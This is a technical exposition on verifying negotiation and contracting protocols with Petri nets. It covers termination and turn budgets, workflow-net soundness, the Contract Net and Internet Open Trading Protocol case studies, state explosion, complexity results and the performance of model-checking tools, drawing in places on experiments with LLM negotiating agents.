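As long as no turn is certain to end the talks, they end with probability one exactly when the chances of ending on successive turns add up to infinity. For 1/(k+1)², the sum is about 0.64, so the talks may never end. For 1/(k+1), the sum is infinite, so the talks are sure to end, but their average length is also infinite. This doesn't contradict the theorem about finite graphs, because chances that depend on the turn number require a separate marking for each turn, which makes the graph an infinite path without a loop. A designer would need to know that the chance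 of acceptance never drops below some fixed ε > 0, whatever the parties have already said.

Experiments with learned agents don't establish such a minimum. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had LLMs bargain over supply contracts for up to ten rounds. In their main experiment, 98.9% of 2,160 negotiations ended in agreement, after an average of about three rounds, and 24 hit the limit. A constant one-third chance of agreement per round would produce similar results, with 1.7% of talks unfinished after ten rounds. But the prompts mentioned both the limit and the lower value of later deals. When Liang and Xu removed the statement about lower value, the average rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02 in the setting they compared. The experiment also can't show what the agents would do at round forty, because talks stopped at round ten.

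For some pairs of agents, the chance of acceptance should be zero. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLMs against a simulated trading partner that never accepts a price worse than its private limit. In a third of the episodes no price suited both sides, so any agreement was a mistake. Twelve models never made that mistake, and the other made it once in 600 episodes. Two agents that behaved this way, with no price acceptable to both and no way to leave, would exchange offers forever, so strong fairness would be a false assumption even though both agents were working correctly.

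### A budget of turns

A better repair makes the talks end whatever the parties want. It adds a place, *turns*, that starts with N tokens, and each counter-offer uses one up. When the tokens run out, the party whose turn it is could otherwise only accept, so the net also needs a way to leave without a deal. *Open* and the two acceptances do not change.

| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
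|---|---|---|
| *buyer-counters* | B, turns | S |
| *seller-counters* | S, turns | B |
| *buyer-walks* | B | no-deal |
| *seller-walks* | S | no-deal |

The graph now has 3N + 4 markings and no loop. With N = 10, it has 34 markings, and the longest run has twelve steps: the opening, ten counter-offers and a final acceptance or walk-away. AF(done ∨ no-deal) holds with no assumption beyond progress. The number of tokens in the turns place falls with each counter-offer, whereas the first bargaining net had no such decreasing quantity. The designer can also make the stronger requirement that the talks take at most twelve steps. This is a safety property, because a log with a thirteenth step is enough to show a violation.

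A deal after three counter-offers leaves seven tokens in the place *turns*. They are harmless here, but a protocol that must meet the stricter standard of soundness would need a step to remove them.

The choice of N, the maximum number of counter-offers, also affects the bargaining. The seller opens, so with N = 10 the seller makes the last counter-offer and the buyer can only accept or reject it. With N = 9 the buyer makes the last one. Making the last counter-offer can be worth money, but a model checker will pass both versions.

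A rule about concessions can replace a turn budget. In TERMS-Bench the parties may not withdraw a concession, but the simulated partner may repeat its last price, so this rule alone doesn't guarantee that the talks end. If every counter-offer had to concede at least one cent, a buyer and seller who start twenty euros apart could make at most 2,000 counter-offers before their prices met.

Round limits are common in research on negotiating agents. In the buyer and seller experiments of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), talks that reach the limit count as rejections. *MACRO-LLM* (2026) describes a method for coordinating LLM agents and proves that its negotiations end within r rounds. The proof relies only on the limit and holds whether or not the agents agree. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using such agents set round limits and rules for escalating stalled talks. In a net, escalation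 would be another way out of the negotiation.

None of these limits helps against a party that stops responding, because a budget counts messages, not time. The marketplace therefore needs its own timeout transition to move the token from B or S to no-deal. The designer then has to assume only that the marketplace makes progress.

### Whether talks have to end

Almost no protocol should require the parties to eventually reach a deal, since that would deny them the right to refuse. A deal is also not always a success. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations.

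Whether the talks themselves have to end depends on what resources they tie up. If the seller holds stock for the buyer while they talk, a buyer who never decides keeps it from other customers, so a limit is reasonable. Each turn also costs both principals money if a paid model produces it. But if nothing is on hold and either side can leave, a principal may be content to let an agent repeat the same low offer for months in case the other side gives in. A protocol that allows this violates AF(done ∨ no-deal), but that may not be a flaw.

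For such protocols, the more useful requirement is that each party can always leave by its own decision, without accepting the other's terms. AG EF done is too weak to express this, since the first bargaining net satisfies that formula even though a party can end the talks there only by agreeing to the other side's latest price. The walk-away steps fix this for the party whose turn it is, but a buyer who is waiting for the seller still can't leave. Giving the buyer a *withdraw* step at S creates a new problem once messages take time to arrive. The withdrawal may cross an acceptance the seller has already sent, and the buyer would then believe the talks had failed while the seller believed there was a contract.

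## Correct termination in contracting protocols

When a withdrawal crosses an acceptance, both parties stop, but they disagree about whether they have a contract. A small net reproduces the problem, starting with the buyer waiting (BW) and the seller deciding (SD).

| Transition | Whose step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *accept* | seller | SD | S-deal, acc |
| *withdraw* | buyer | BW | B-none, wd |
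| *hear-accept* | buyer | BW, acc | B-deal |
| *hear-withdraw* | seller | SD, wd | S-none |

The reachability graph has six markings, and three are dead. {B-deal, S-deal} and {B-none, S-none} are acceptable end states. In the third, {B-none, S-deal, acc, wd}, the buyer has recorded no deal, the seller has recorded a deal, and each has an unread message from the other.

That ending is faulty because messages are left unread and the parties disagree about the outcome. A standard called soundness covers leftovers such as unread messages. Detecting disagreement requires a separate check that the parties' beliefs are consistent, where a party's "belief" is the outcome it has recorded.

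### Soundness

Wil van der Aalst defined soundness in 1997 for nets that describe business procedures, such as the processing of an insurance claim. A workflow net has one place i where every case starts, with no arrows into it, and one place o where every case ends, with no arrows out of it. Every other place and transition lies on some path from i to o. Let {o} be the marking with one token in o and none anywhere else. The net is sound if, starting from a single token in i:

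1. from every reachable marking, some continuation leads to {o};
2. {o} is the only reachable marking with a token in o;
3. every transition fires in some run.

The purchase nets start and end with two tokens, so they need a *begin* step that turns a token in i into tokens in B0 and S0, and a *finish* step that turns tokens in Bend and Send into one in o. With these additions, the repaired purchase is sound. The original purchase breaks the first condition because no step can fire from {B1, S1}, and it breaks the third because *ship* and *pay* are dead.

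A sound net can still let a case end with the parties disagreeing about whether they have a deal. Suppose the designer of the crossing net adds a *begin* step and three finishing steps, one for each dead marking. Each finishing step takes all the tokens in its marking and puts one in o. The net now meets all three conditions for soundness, but one of the finishing steps closes a case in which only the seller has recorded a deal.

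The designer could repair the disagreement itself by letting the seller's answer decide. A buyer who asks to withdraw would wait for either a confirmation or an acceptance already on its way, and the acceptance would be binding. The records would then always agree, but the buyer could no longer leave without hearing from the seller. Under the opposite rule, an acceptance would count only once the buyer had confirmed it, so the seller would have to wait instead.

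### Joining the end to the start

Van der Aalst also proved a theorem that reduces soundness to two properties that Petri-net tools already check. The theorem uses an enlarged net, formed by adding a transition t* that takes a token from o and puts one in i. The original net is sound exactly when the enlarged net is bounded and all its transitions are live in Petri's sense.

Suppose first that the enlarged net is live and bounded. Because t* is live, some continuation from any reachable marking puts a token in o. If other tokens X remained, firing t* would produce the initial marking plus X, which is strictly larger than the initial marking, so the net would be unbounded. Every case can therefore finish, and no other tokens remain when it does. For the third condition, take a run of the enlarged net that fires some transition t. The part after the last t* before t, up to and including t,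 is a run of the original net, because t* always restores exactly the initial marking.

Now suppose the original net is sound. Every reachable marking can lead to {o}, t* leads from there back to the start, and each transition fires in some run from the start, so the enlarged net is live. If the enlarged net were unbounded, some run would pass through a marking M and later through a larger one, M + X. Some sequence of steps leads from M to {o}, and the same sequence from M + X would end with X left over, which the second condition rules out.

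The bargaining net is the hard case for this standard. Its *reopen* transition, from done back to start, is t*, and the net with *reopen* is live and never has more than one token, so by the theorem the net without *reopen* is sound. Yet the two parties can still exchange counter-offers forever, because the first condition of soundness requires only that done remain reachable from every reachable state (AG EF done), not that every run eventually reach it (the stronger AF done).

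By contrast, the version with a budget of N counter-offers always ends but can leave unused turns behind. A clean-up step can remove them one by one, but the closing step must then wait until none are left, and an ordinary Petri net cannot test whether a place is empty. The usual solution is to count the used turns too.

| Transition | Takes tokens from | Puts tokens in |
|---|---|---|
| *open* | start | B, and N in turns |
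| *buyer-counters* | B, turns | S, used |
| *seller-counters* | S, turns | B, used |
| acceptances and walk-aways | B or S | over |
| *tidy* | over, turns | over, used |
| *close* | over, and N from used | end |

Between *open* and *close*, the places turns and used always hold N tokens together. *Close* can fire only when all N are in used, leaving turns empty. For N ≥ 2, the net is sound and has no loop. With N = 10, it has 24 markings, and every run takes exactly 13 steps because each of the ten tokens moves once, either in a counter-offer or in the tidying.

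### The Contract Net protocol

The Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, is a simple procedure for awarding a task. An auctioneer announces the task to a number of bidders, and each bids or refuses. Once all have answered, the auctioneer accepts at most one bid and rejects the others. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, later adopted a slightly modified version.

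Billington and Gupta (2007, in Jensen, ed., *Eighth Workshop and Tutorial on Practical Use of Coloured Petri Nets*) modelled the protocol as a coloured net with six places and ten transitions. One place holds the auctioneer's record of each bidder, and another holds the bidders' states. Two are message channels, one for each direction, and a fifth counts the answers. The sixth holds a single token that a grant uses up, so the auctioneer can't grant a second bid.

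The model rests on five assumptions:

1. The auctioneer knows all the bidders beforehand.
2. Messages carry only their names, such as "bid" or "refuse", without a price or any other content.
3. The auctioneer receives every answer before choosing, so there are no deadlines.
4. The channels lose nothing, though messages may arrive in any order.
5. The protocol ends with the award and leaves out the work that follows.

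With one bidder, the graph is small enough to print in full.

| Marking | Auctioneer's record | Bidder's state | In transit | Arcs leading out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ready | waiting for a task | nothing | *announce* to 2 |
| 2 | waiting for an answer | waiting for a task | announcement | *hear-task* to 3 |
| 3 | waiting for an answer | deciding | nothing | *refuse* to 4; *bid* to 5 |
| 4 | waiting for an answer | no contract | refusal | *hear-refusal* to 6 |
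| 5 | waiting for an answer | waiting for a result | bid | *hear-bid* to 7 |
| 6 | no contract | no contract | nothing | none |
| 7 | bid received | waiting for a result | nothing | *grant* to 8; *reject* to 9 |
| 8 | contract | waiting for a result | grant | *hear-grant* to 10 |
| 9 | no contract | waiting for a result | rejection | *hear-rejection* to 6 |
| 10 | contract | contract | nothing | none |

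Both dead markings, 6 and 10, are intended ends. In marking 8 the two records differ because the bidder has not yet read the grant. This is allowed because consistency of beliefs requires the records to agree only at the end.

Billington and Gupta ran the search for up to six bidders. The last run took more than an hour.

| Bidders | Markings | Arcs | Dead markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
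| 2 | 54 | 93 | 3 |
| 3 | 290 | 721 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,578 | 5,185 | 5 |
| 5 | 8,798 | 36,181 | 6 |
| 6 | 50,238 | 248,833 | 7 |

For n bidders, the number of markings is 6ⁿ + 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ + 2n·3ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. It grows this fast because each bidder can be at a different stage. The number of endings grows by only one with each extra bidder. In one ending nobody has the contract, and in each of the others a different bidder has it. In every ending both channels are empty, and any bidder who has recorded a contract is the one the auctioneer has recorded it for.

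In all six cases the graph has no loop and no dead transition, neither channel ever holds more messages than there are bidders, and the dead markings form a home space, meaning that every reachable marking can reach at least one of them. A home space extends the idea of a home state to protocols with several proper endings, and serves as the first condition of soundness.

### From six bidders to any number

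These results are proved only for one to six bidders. Billington and Gupta conjectured that the same pattern holds for any number of bidders and left the proof to future work. A short argument proves the conjecture for their model.

After the announcement, every step moves one bidder's negotiation forward a stage, and no step moves any negotiation back. Each negotiation then has at most five steps left: the bidder reads the announcement and bids, the auctioneer reads the bid and decides, and the bidder reads the decision. With n bidders, a run has at most 5n + 1 steps, including the announcement, or 31 for six bidders. Every run therefore ends, assuming only progress.

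A run stops only when every bidder has finished, because until then some step is always possible. If a message is in transit, its recipient can read it. If a bidder is still deciding, it can bid or refuse. Otherwise everyone has answered, and the auctioneer can reject any bid that still awaits a decision. Since there is only one token for a grant, either one of the n bidders has the contract at the end or none does, which gives n + 1 possible endings. The auctioneer records a contract only in the step that sends the grant, and the bidder records one only when it reads the grant, so their records agree.

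The progress assumption is demanding here because of the third modelling assumption. The auctioneer chooses only after everyone has answered, so one bidder who never answers prevents any award. Billington and Gupta consider it reasonable to omit a deadline for software agents and preferred suppliers, and propose adding deadlines in later work. A deadline would let the auctioneer go ahead without the silent bidder, but a bid could then arrive after the decision, and the designer would have to specify how each side handles it.

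### Whether Petri nets suit the task

The study was also a reply to Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, who had argued that Petri nets were unsuited to modelling and analysing the Contract Net protocol. In 2004 they had verified the protocol with statecharts and an extended form of dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about actions, and proved termination and consistency of beliefs.

According to Billington and Gupta, the critics had based this judgement on a 2001 net by Nowostawski, Purvis and Cranefield. It repeated the same structure for each of three bidders and had no inscriptions to specify what data the tokens carried. Billington and Gupta replied that these were faults of that particular net, and that the critics had misunderstood coloured Petri nets. Their own model fits on one page and doesn't need redrawing when the number of bidders changes.

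A working model is a good answer to the claim that nets can't do the job, but it doesn't establish that they do it better than logic. Both methods proved termination and agreement. The net analysis also ruled out livelocks, counted the possible endings and gave the limit on messages in the channels. The same drawing covers any number of bidders, but the proof by search had to be repeated for each number. The argument about stages covers every number, but it relies on this protocol being simple.

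### Provisional grants

The basic protocol allows each bidder one bid. In an extension that Aknine, Pinson and Shakun published in 2004, bidders can improve their bids and deal with several auctioneers at once. Each bidder first sends a temporary bid. The auctioneer provisionally accepts one and provisionally rejects the rest. The chosen bidder then sends a definitive bid, while the others may send better temporary ones. If the definitive bid is still the best, the auctioneer confirms it and the negotiation ends. Otherwise the auctioneer rejects it, provisionally or for good, and provisionally accepts another bid.

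In *Modelling and Analysing the Contract Net Protocol*, Billington, Gupta and Gallasch (2008) checked this extension with one auctioneer and up to five bidders. As before, they assumed known bidders, no deadlines and channels that lose no messages. They also assumed that every bidder has enough resources to bid and always bids.

| Bidders | Markings | Groups of mutually reachable markings | Dead markings | Dead transitions |
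|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 115 | 50 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 934 | 290 | 4 | none |
| 4 | 7,761 | 1,546 | 5 | none |
| 5 | 63,542 | 7,658 | 6 | none |

The graphs contain loops, since there are fewer groups than markings and without loops every marking would form its own group. With one bidder, nine of the fifteen markings belong to a single group, and the negotiation can cycle among them forever. The auctioneer provisionally rejects a bid, the bidder sends another, and the auctioneer provisionally rejects that one too.

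The dead markings again form a home space, so the protocol can always still reach an end, and whenever it ends, the two sides agree about the contract. Billington and colleagues proved this for one to five bidders and conjectured it for any number. They also made the stronger claim that "the protocol will always terminate correctly". As with the bargaining net, this claim needs a fairness assumption, which they mention when they discuss livelocks.

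The fairness assumption also has to cover each of the auctioneer's possible decisions separately. Their net has a single transition for the auctioneer's decision on a definitive bid, and a variable determines whether the decision is a confirmed grant, a confirmed rejection or a provisional rejection. If the auctioneer always chooses provisional rejection, that transition fires repeatedly, so the run is fair to the transition even though it never ends. Billington and colleagues credit Aknine and colleagues with a proof that the protocol converges, but the net leaves out the content of the bids, so nothing in it distinguishes a later round from an earlier one.

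Some dead transitions in the table aren't mistakes. With a single bidder, the auctioneer has nobody else to reject or turn to, so three transitions for dealing with other bidders can't fire. With two bidders, only one of the three is dead, and in the tests with three to five bidders, none is. Under a literal reading of soundness, a correct protocol with a single bidder would fail.

The analysis covered only one auctioneer, so it could not detect faults that involve two. For example, a bidder might win a task from each of two auctioneers but be able to carry out only one. Billington and colleagues justify the restriction by pointing out that auctioneers act independently, but the auctioneers still share the bidder's capacity.

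### Endings that nobody intended

Both Contract Net studies confirmed that the protocols worked as intended. But in the same 2007 workshop proceedings, Bacarin, van der Aalst and colleagues reported unexpected dead markings in a negotiation protocol for agricultural supply chains. In their example, four farms negotiated over products such as blueberries and peaches through auctions, ballots and one-to-one bargaining. In one configuration, the model did not put back a token needed for the next round, so the negotiation could not continue.

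They also found a synchronisation problem that could arise when a negotiation failed and the parties considered a new strategy. Their solution relied on features of the example, so they left the general problem for a later version. The part of the model that handled ballots also had six dead transitions. Two resulted from simplifications they made to complete the search, and the other four concerned vetoes, which none of the farms in the example could cast.

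The Internet Open Trading Protocol (IOTP), a more public case, was a proposal for online shopping from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Burdett (2000) set out its rules in *Internet Open Trading Protocol*, a memo that by its own account "does not specify an Internet standard of any kind". In an IOTP purchase, a consumer agrees an offer with a merchant, pays a payment handler and receives the goods from a delivery handler. The merchant may first ask the consumer to prove their identity.

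Ouyang, Kristensen and Billington (2001) modelled this purchase as a coloured Petri net in a paper for the *Third Workshop and Tutorial on Practical Use of Coloured Petri Nets*. The net's graph had 244 markings and 490 arcs, with no dead transitions and five dead markings.

| How the purchase ended | Consumer | Merchant | Payment handler | Delivery handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cancelled during the identity check or the offer | cancelled | cancelled | not started | not started |
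| cancelled during payment | cancelled | finished | cancelled | not started |
| completed without a separate delivery stage | finished | finished | finished | not started |
| completed after a separate delivery stage | finished | finished | finished | finished |
| cancelled during delivery | cancelled | finished | finished | cancelled |

The five endings form a home space, and Ouyang and colleagues judged all of them consistent. Their judgement holds for each pair of parties that deal directly. For example, if the consumer and the payment handler cancel the payment, both record a cancellation. But the merchant's "finished" then means only that the merchant and the consumer had agreed on the offer, so a merchant's program would be wrong to treat it as a sale.

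The last ending is bad for the consumer, who has paid without receiving the delivery, even though all the records are accurate. IOTP has a separate refund transaction, but nothing in the purchase starts one.

This first model also left out lost messages, error handling and cancellation at arbitrary moments. During payment, the consumer and the payment handler take turns, and each can cancel only on its own turn. If the consumer could cancel while waiting, it might send the cancellation just as the payment handler sent the receipt. The payment handler would then record a completed payment and the consumer a cancelled one, the same disagreement as in the crossing net.

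Ouyang and Billington (2004), in *An Improved Formal Specification of the Internet Open Trading Protocol*, added procedures for errors and arbitrary cancellation. Further studies by the same group found deficiencies in how IOTP transactions terminate. Katsaros, Odontidis and Gousidou-Koutita (2005), in *Colored Petri Net based model checking and failure analysis for E-commerce protocols*, list the faults researchers had looked for in IOTP: deadlocks, livelocks, unexpected dead transitions and inconsistent terminal states. They point out that checks on the shape of the graph don't cover everything a trading protocol has to guarantee.

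A protocol can also be checked against a separate specification of what it should do for its users. In *On Verifying the Internet Open Trading Protocol*, Ouyang and Billington (2003) derived from such a specification all the sequences of events that users should be able to observe. They then hid the internal steps in their model of the protocol and compared the remaining sequences with the permitted ones. This comparison can expose a protocol that stops cleanly after doing the wrong thing. However, it would catch a purchase that ends with the goods paid for but undelivered only if the specification forbids that outcome.

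## How large the search becomes

Billington and Gupta stopped at six bidders because each extra bidder multiplied the Contract Net's markings by between five and six. Until the auctioneer has everyone's answer, each bidder is at one of six stages: the announcement is on its way, the bidder is deciding, a bid is on its way, a refusal is on its way, the auctioneer has recorded a bid, or the auctioneer has recorded a refusal. Each bidder's stage is independent of the others', so n bidders can be in 6ⁿ combinations, which is why the factor approaches six. By the formula for the whole graph, ten bidders would give about 61 million markings and twenty about 3.7 × 10¹⁵.

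Researchers call this growth state explosion. In the 2007 workshop proceedings that Jensen edited, Kristensen and Westergaard describe it as the main limitation of verification by search. Even a few parties can cause it. Adobbati and Mikulski cite a voting model with four voters and one coercer that has almost 300,000 states and 7 million transitions.

### The worst case in theory

Complexity theory describes how the time and memory needed to answer a question grow with the size of the net's description, for the hardest nets of each size. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. A question is in PSPACE if a program can answer it with memory that grows only polynomially, though it may take exponential time. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every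 other question in it.

| Question | Worst-case cost | For a protocol designer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the net reach exactly this marking? | decidable, Ackermann-complete | no practical method for all nets, so put a limit on every channel |
| Can it reach a marking with at least these tokens? (coverability) | EXPSPACE-complete | covers many forbidden states and dead transitions, even with unlimited channels |
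| Reachability, deadlock or liveness, with at most one token per place | PSPACE-complete | a search always finishes, but may take too long |
| Is the workflow net sound? | EXPSPACE-complete | easier than general reachability |
| Is it sound for any number of cases at once? | PSPACE-complete | easier still |
| Can a free-choice net deadlock? | NP-complete | often feasible, with no guarantee |
| Is a free-choice net live and bounded? | polynomial time | fast, but few message protocols qualify |

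Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that general reachability is decidable, but its complexity remained unknown for another forty years. Leroux and Schmitz proved in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) that the Ackermann function is an upper bound on that complexity. No method can do fundamentally better, as Czerwiński and Orlikowski proved in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) and Leroux proved independently in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021).

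Czerwiński and Orlikowski define the Ackermann function using a sequence of functions. F₁(n) is 2n, and Fₖ(n) is the result of applying Fₖ₋₁ n times, starting from 1. So F₂(n) is 2ⁿ, and F₃(n) is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function's value at n is Fₙ(n). Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and the fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos.

The hard cases use the requirement that nothing be left over. An ordinary net cannot test whether a place is empty, but Czerwiński and Orlikowski build nets in which a wrong test leaves extra tokens behind. Suppose places c and d always hold M tokens between them, and two budget places hold b and M·b tokens. To test that c is empty, the net removes two tokens from the first budget place. It then moves tokens from d to c and back, removing one token from the second budget place for each move. It can make 2M moves only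 if c was empty. Otherwise it makes fewer, and the second budget place ends with tokens left over. A run that finishes with both budget places empty has therefore made every test correctly. A small net can use such tests to imitate a computer whose memory is bounded only by an enormous M.

Coverability cannot require a place to be empty, so this construction doesn't work for it. *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (2018) notes that coverability has been known to be EXPSPACE-complete since the late 1970s. "Can tokens be in both B1 and Send?" and "Can *ship* ever fire?" are both coverability questions. Leroux, in *Compiling Petri Net Mutual Reachability in Presburger* (2022), reports that efficient tools exist for coverability but not for general reachability. Deadlock is as hard as general reachability, since Cheng, Esparza and Palsberg, in *Complexity Results for 1-safe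 Nets* (1995), give a quick way to turn any reachability question into a deadlock question.

A protocol may have only one or two unlimited channels, and several results from 2026 concern such cases. They treat a net as a few counters, one for each unlimited place, plus a list of control states for everything else. The first purchase net with reminders has one counter, which counts the reminders. Reachability is NP-complete with one counter and PSPACE-complete with two. *3-VASS Reachability is in EXPSPACE* (2026) lowered the upper bound for three counters to exponential space.

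*Reachability in 3-VAS* (Kamiński and Lasota, 2026) proves that reachability is PSPACE-complete for nets with three or four counters and no control states. *Reachability in Five-Dimensional Vector Addition Systems Is PSPACE-Complete* (Chen, Fu and Fu, 2026) proves the same for five counters. These results are of limited help here because the number of control states can grow exponentially with the number of parties. Chen, Fu and Fu cite a result that, with control states, nine counters are enough to make the required computation grow like a tower of exponentials.

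If no place ever holds more than one token, the graph is finite and a search must end. Cheng and colleagues describe a program that follows one run at a time and stores only the current marking and a step count. For |P| places this takes about 2|P| bits, or 20 bits for the purchase net. The program can stop following a run after 2^|P| steps, because a longer run must repeat a marking. It therefore needs little memory, but it may have to try an exponential number of runs.

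Soundness is easier to check than the standard method suggested. Van der Aalst's theorem reduces it to boundedness and liveness of the enlarged net, and liveness in general is as hard as reachability. *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) replaces liveness with two easier conditions: the enlarged net can always return to its initial marking, and every transition can fire at least once. Checking both takes at most exponential space.

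They also studied generalised soundness, which requires that any number of cases started together can all finish. This matters when several purchases share a net whose tokens don't record which purchase they belong to. One of their example nets is sound for a single case, but two cases started together can get stuck with only one finished. Generalised soundness is a stronger requirement than soundness for a single case, but it is computationally easier to check.

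In a free-choice net, transitions that share an input place have no other inputs, so a choice never depends on tokens elsewhere. Blondin and colleagues point out that a program can decide in polynomial time whether such a net is both live and bounded. By van der Aalst's theorem, the same check decides soundness. The one-token bargaining net is free-choice, but the purchase net is not, because *hear-accept* and *hear-reject* share S0 and each also needs its own message. For the same reason, a protocol is not free-choice if a party waits for one of several messages and each has its own channel.

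### The SPICA negotiations

In *Towards Modeling and Simulating a Multi-party Negotiation Protocol with Colored Petri Nets*, Bacarin, van der Aalst and colleagues ran into state explosion when they checked SPICA, their supply-chain protocol. The parties use ballots, auctions and bargaining to fill in the blanks of a draft contract between a dairy and four farms. The coloured net has 31 subnets, with about 300 places and 200 transitions in total.

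In the first version the tokens carried real prices and quantities, and the graph was far too large. Bacarin and colleagues then restricted the values to a range such as −1 to +1 and had the model choose each answer at random, regardless of the offer. The search still did not finish after several hours on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory, so they split the net into separate models for bargains, ballots and auctions.

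The program searched the bargaining model completely. The ballot model was too large to search completely with four farms, but with two it had 6,387 markings and the search took 26 seconds. The auction model was still too large after similar cuts. After 43,000 seconds (about twelve hours), the program had found 241,569 markings and had not finished.

Computers have become much faster since 2007, but if each extra party multiplies the number of markings by six, even a computer a thousand times faster can handle fewer than four more parties in the same time.

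The analysis was still worth doing because it exposed the unexpected dead markings. A deadlock found in a partial search is a real fault in the model, since the path to it proves that it is reachable, but the search can't rule out others. The simplifications also mean that the analysis can't detect faults that require more than two farms in a ballot, or faults that arise when the leader gives up on a ballot and tries an auction instead, because the two are modelled separately.

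### Ways to search less

Partial-order reduction shrinks the search when steps don't affect one another. Suppose ten buyers each make a repaired purchase from a different seller. One purchase has eight markings, so ten together have 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. But the order in which separate purchases take their steps can't create or remove a deadlock, so the program can follow the first purchase to its end, then the second, and so on, which takes only 71 markings. In general, the program chooses a set of transitions at each marking that steps outside the set can't interfere with, and fires only those. A common version uses "stubborn sets", one of the techniques that tools reported using in the Model Checking Contest (2024), a yearly comparison of Petri-net software. The method removes redundant orderings but keeps real choices. In the Contract Net, each bidder can bid or refuse before the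 auctioneer decides, so even the reduced graph at least doubles with every added bidder. The reduced graph may also omit a forbidden marking, so the program has to choose its sets to suit the property it is checking.

Symmetry reduction treats markings as the same if they differ only in which of several identical parties is doing what. For the Contract Net, it is enough to record how many bidders are at each stage. Counting the resulting patterns for the basic protocol gives these figures:

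| Bidders | All markings | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50,238 | 526 |
| 10 | 60,917,862 | 3,169 |
| 20 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 53,761 |

The number of patterns grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of bidders, which is manageable. But the method requires parties that are interchangeable in the net, and the farms in the full SPICA model had different production capacities, so swapping two of them would have changed the negotiation. Coloured nets suit the method because identical parties differ only in the colour of their tokens. In 2007, however, Kristensen and Westergaard reported only experimental support for the method in CPN Tools, the program that Bacarin and colleagues used.

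Unfolding replaces the reachability graph with a loop-free version of the net that is larger than the original. It copies each transition, and the places it fills, once for every history that can lead to its firing. Independent steps stay unordered. The repaired purchase unfolds into seven steps, and ten separate purchases into seventy. If a protocol has loops, the program stops extending a branch once it would only repeat markings already covered. CPNunf, a tool by Januzaj in the 2007 proceedings, unfolds coloured nets with a method by Kenneth McMillan. The program must still search the unfolding for deadlocks or forbidden markings, but reachability is NP-complete in a loop-free 1-safe net, compared with PSPACE-complete in 1-safe nets generally. Unfoldings become large when one step waits for many parties that have each made a choice. For example, the auctioneer's decision in the Contract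 Net needs a separate copy for every combination of bids and refusals.

A designer can also avoid building the whole model. Adobbati and Mikulski give a procedure that looks for dead steps in only part of a system of agents. It doesn't improve the worst case, but the part it searches can be much smaller than the whole system.

Tools usually combine many methods. The methods that entrants reported in the Model Checking Contest (2025) include decision diagrams, which store large sets of markings in compressed form, and general-purpose solvers for logical formulas. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six tools on 1,953 instances of 147 models. Each run had 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 or 60 minutes. The table shows the number of values that the most productive tool found, divided by the number the contest requested.

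| Type of question | Most productive tool | Values found |
|---|---|---|
| size of the whole reachability graph | tedd | 70% |
| deadlock, dead transitions, liveness and similar | ITS-Tools | 94% |
| most tokens a place can hold | ITS-Tools | 96% |
| reachability formulas | Tapaal | 96% |
| LTL formulas | Tapaal | 93% |
| CTL formulas | Tapaal | 74% |

Checking for deadlock was easier than measuring the whole graph, since a tool can often settle the question with a short counterexample or an argument about the net's structure. The CTL result is less encouraging for checking properties such as AG EF done. The models come from many fields and the contest generates new formulas each year, so none of these figures is a success rate for trading protocols.

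The tools also differed in reliability. Kordon and colleagues counted no errors among the 182,819 values they assessed for Tapaal, but 147 among the 45,041 for TY, a new tool whose developer used generative AI. A designer should confirm an important result with a second tool.

### Prices, timers and sub-agents

Some features make a question undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every net. Prices with finitely many values do not cause this, although a token that records both sides' latest offers to the cent, up to 100 euros, has about 100 million possible colours. If a price can be any whole number, it can serve as a counter, and a guard can test whether it is zero. A net with two such counters can carry out any computation, so no program can decide for every such net whether it deadlocks.

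Designers can keep the search smaller by leaving out the amounts and allowing any offer to be either accepted or rejected. The simpler net then includes every outcome a pricing rule could produce, so any marking it can't reach is also unreachable in the detailed net. However, it can miss deadlocks, because the detailed net can get stuck if its rules allow neither acceptance nor rejection at some price.

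Timers make a net harder to check when a channel can hold any number of messages. Suppose a seller must read any waiting message at once, and a timeout fires after one second if there was nothing to read. The timeout then proves that the channel was empty, which ordinary nets cannot test. With two unlimited channels, the net can again carry out any computation. A simpler model lets the timeout fire at any moment, whether or not a message is waiting. This model allows every run of the timed net, plus some that real clocks would prevent, so a check may find forbidden states that the timed net never reaches.

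Cancellation can have a similar effect if a single step cancels an order by emptying all its channels, however many messages they hold. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) completes a proof that all existing variants of soundness are undecidable for nets with such steps. Four of these steps are enough to make generalised soundness undecidable. If every channel has a limit, these steps no longer cause undecidability, because ordinary transitions can empty the channels for each possible number of messages.

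An agent that hires sub-agents, which may hire others, creates new parties while the protocol runs. An ordinary net has a fixed set of places and can't distinguish an unlimited number of these parties. In a recursive Petri net, a step can start a new copy of the net with its own tokens. The parent receives that step's output only when the copy finishes, which also removes any copies it started. A marking is therefore a tree of ordinary markings. A deadlock is a tree, other than an intended end state, in which no copy can take a step.

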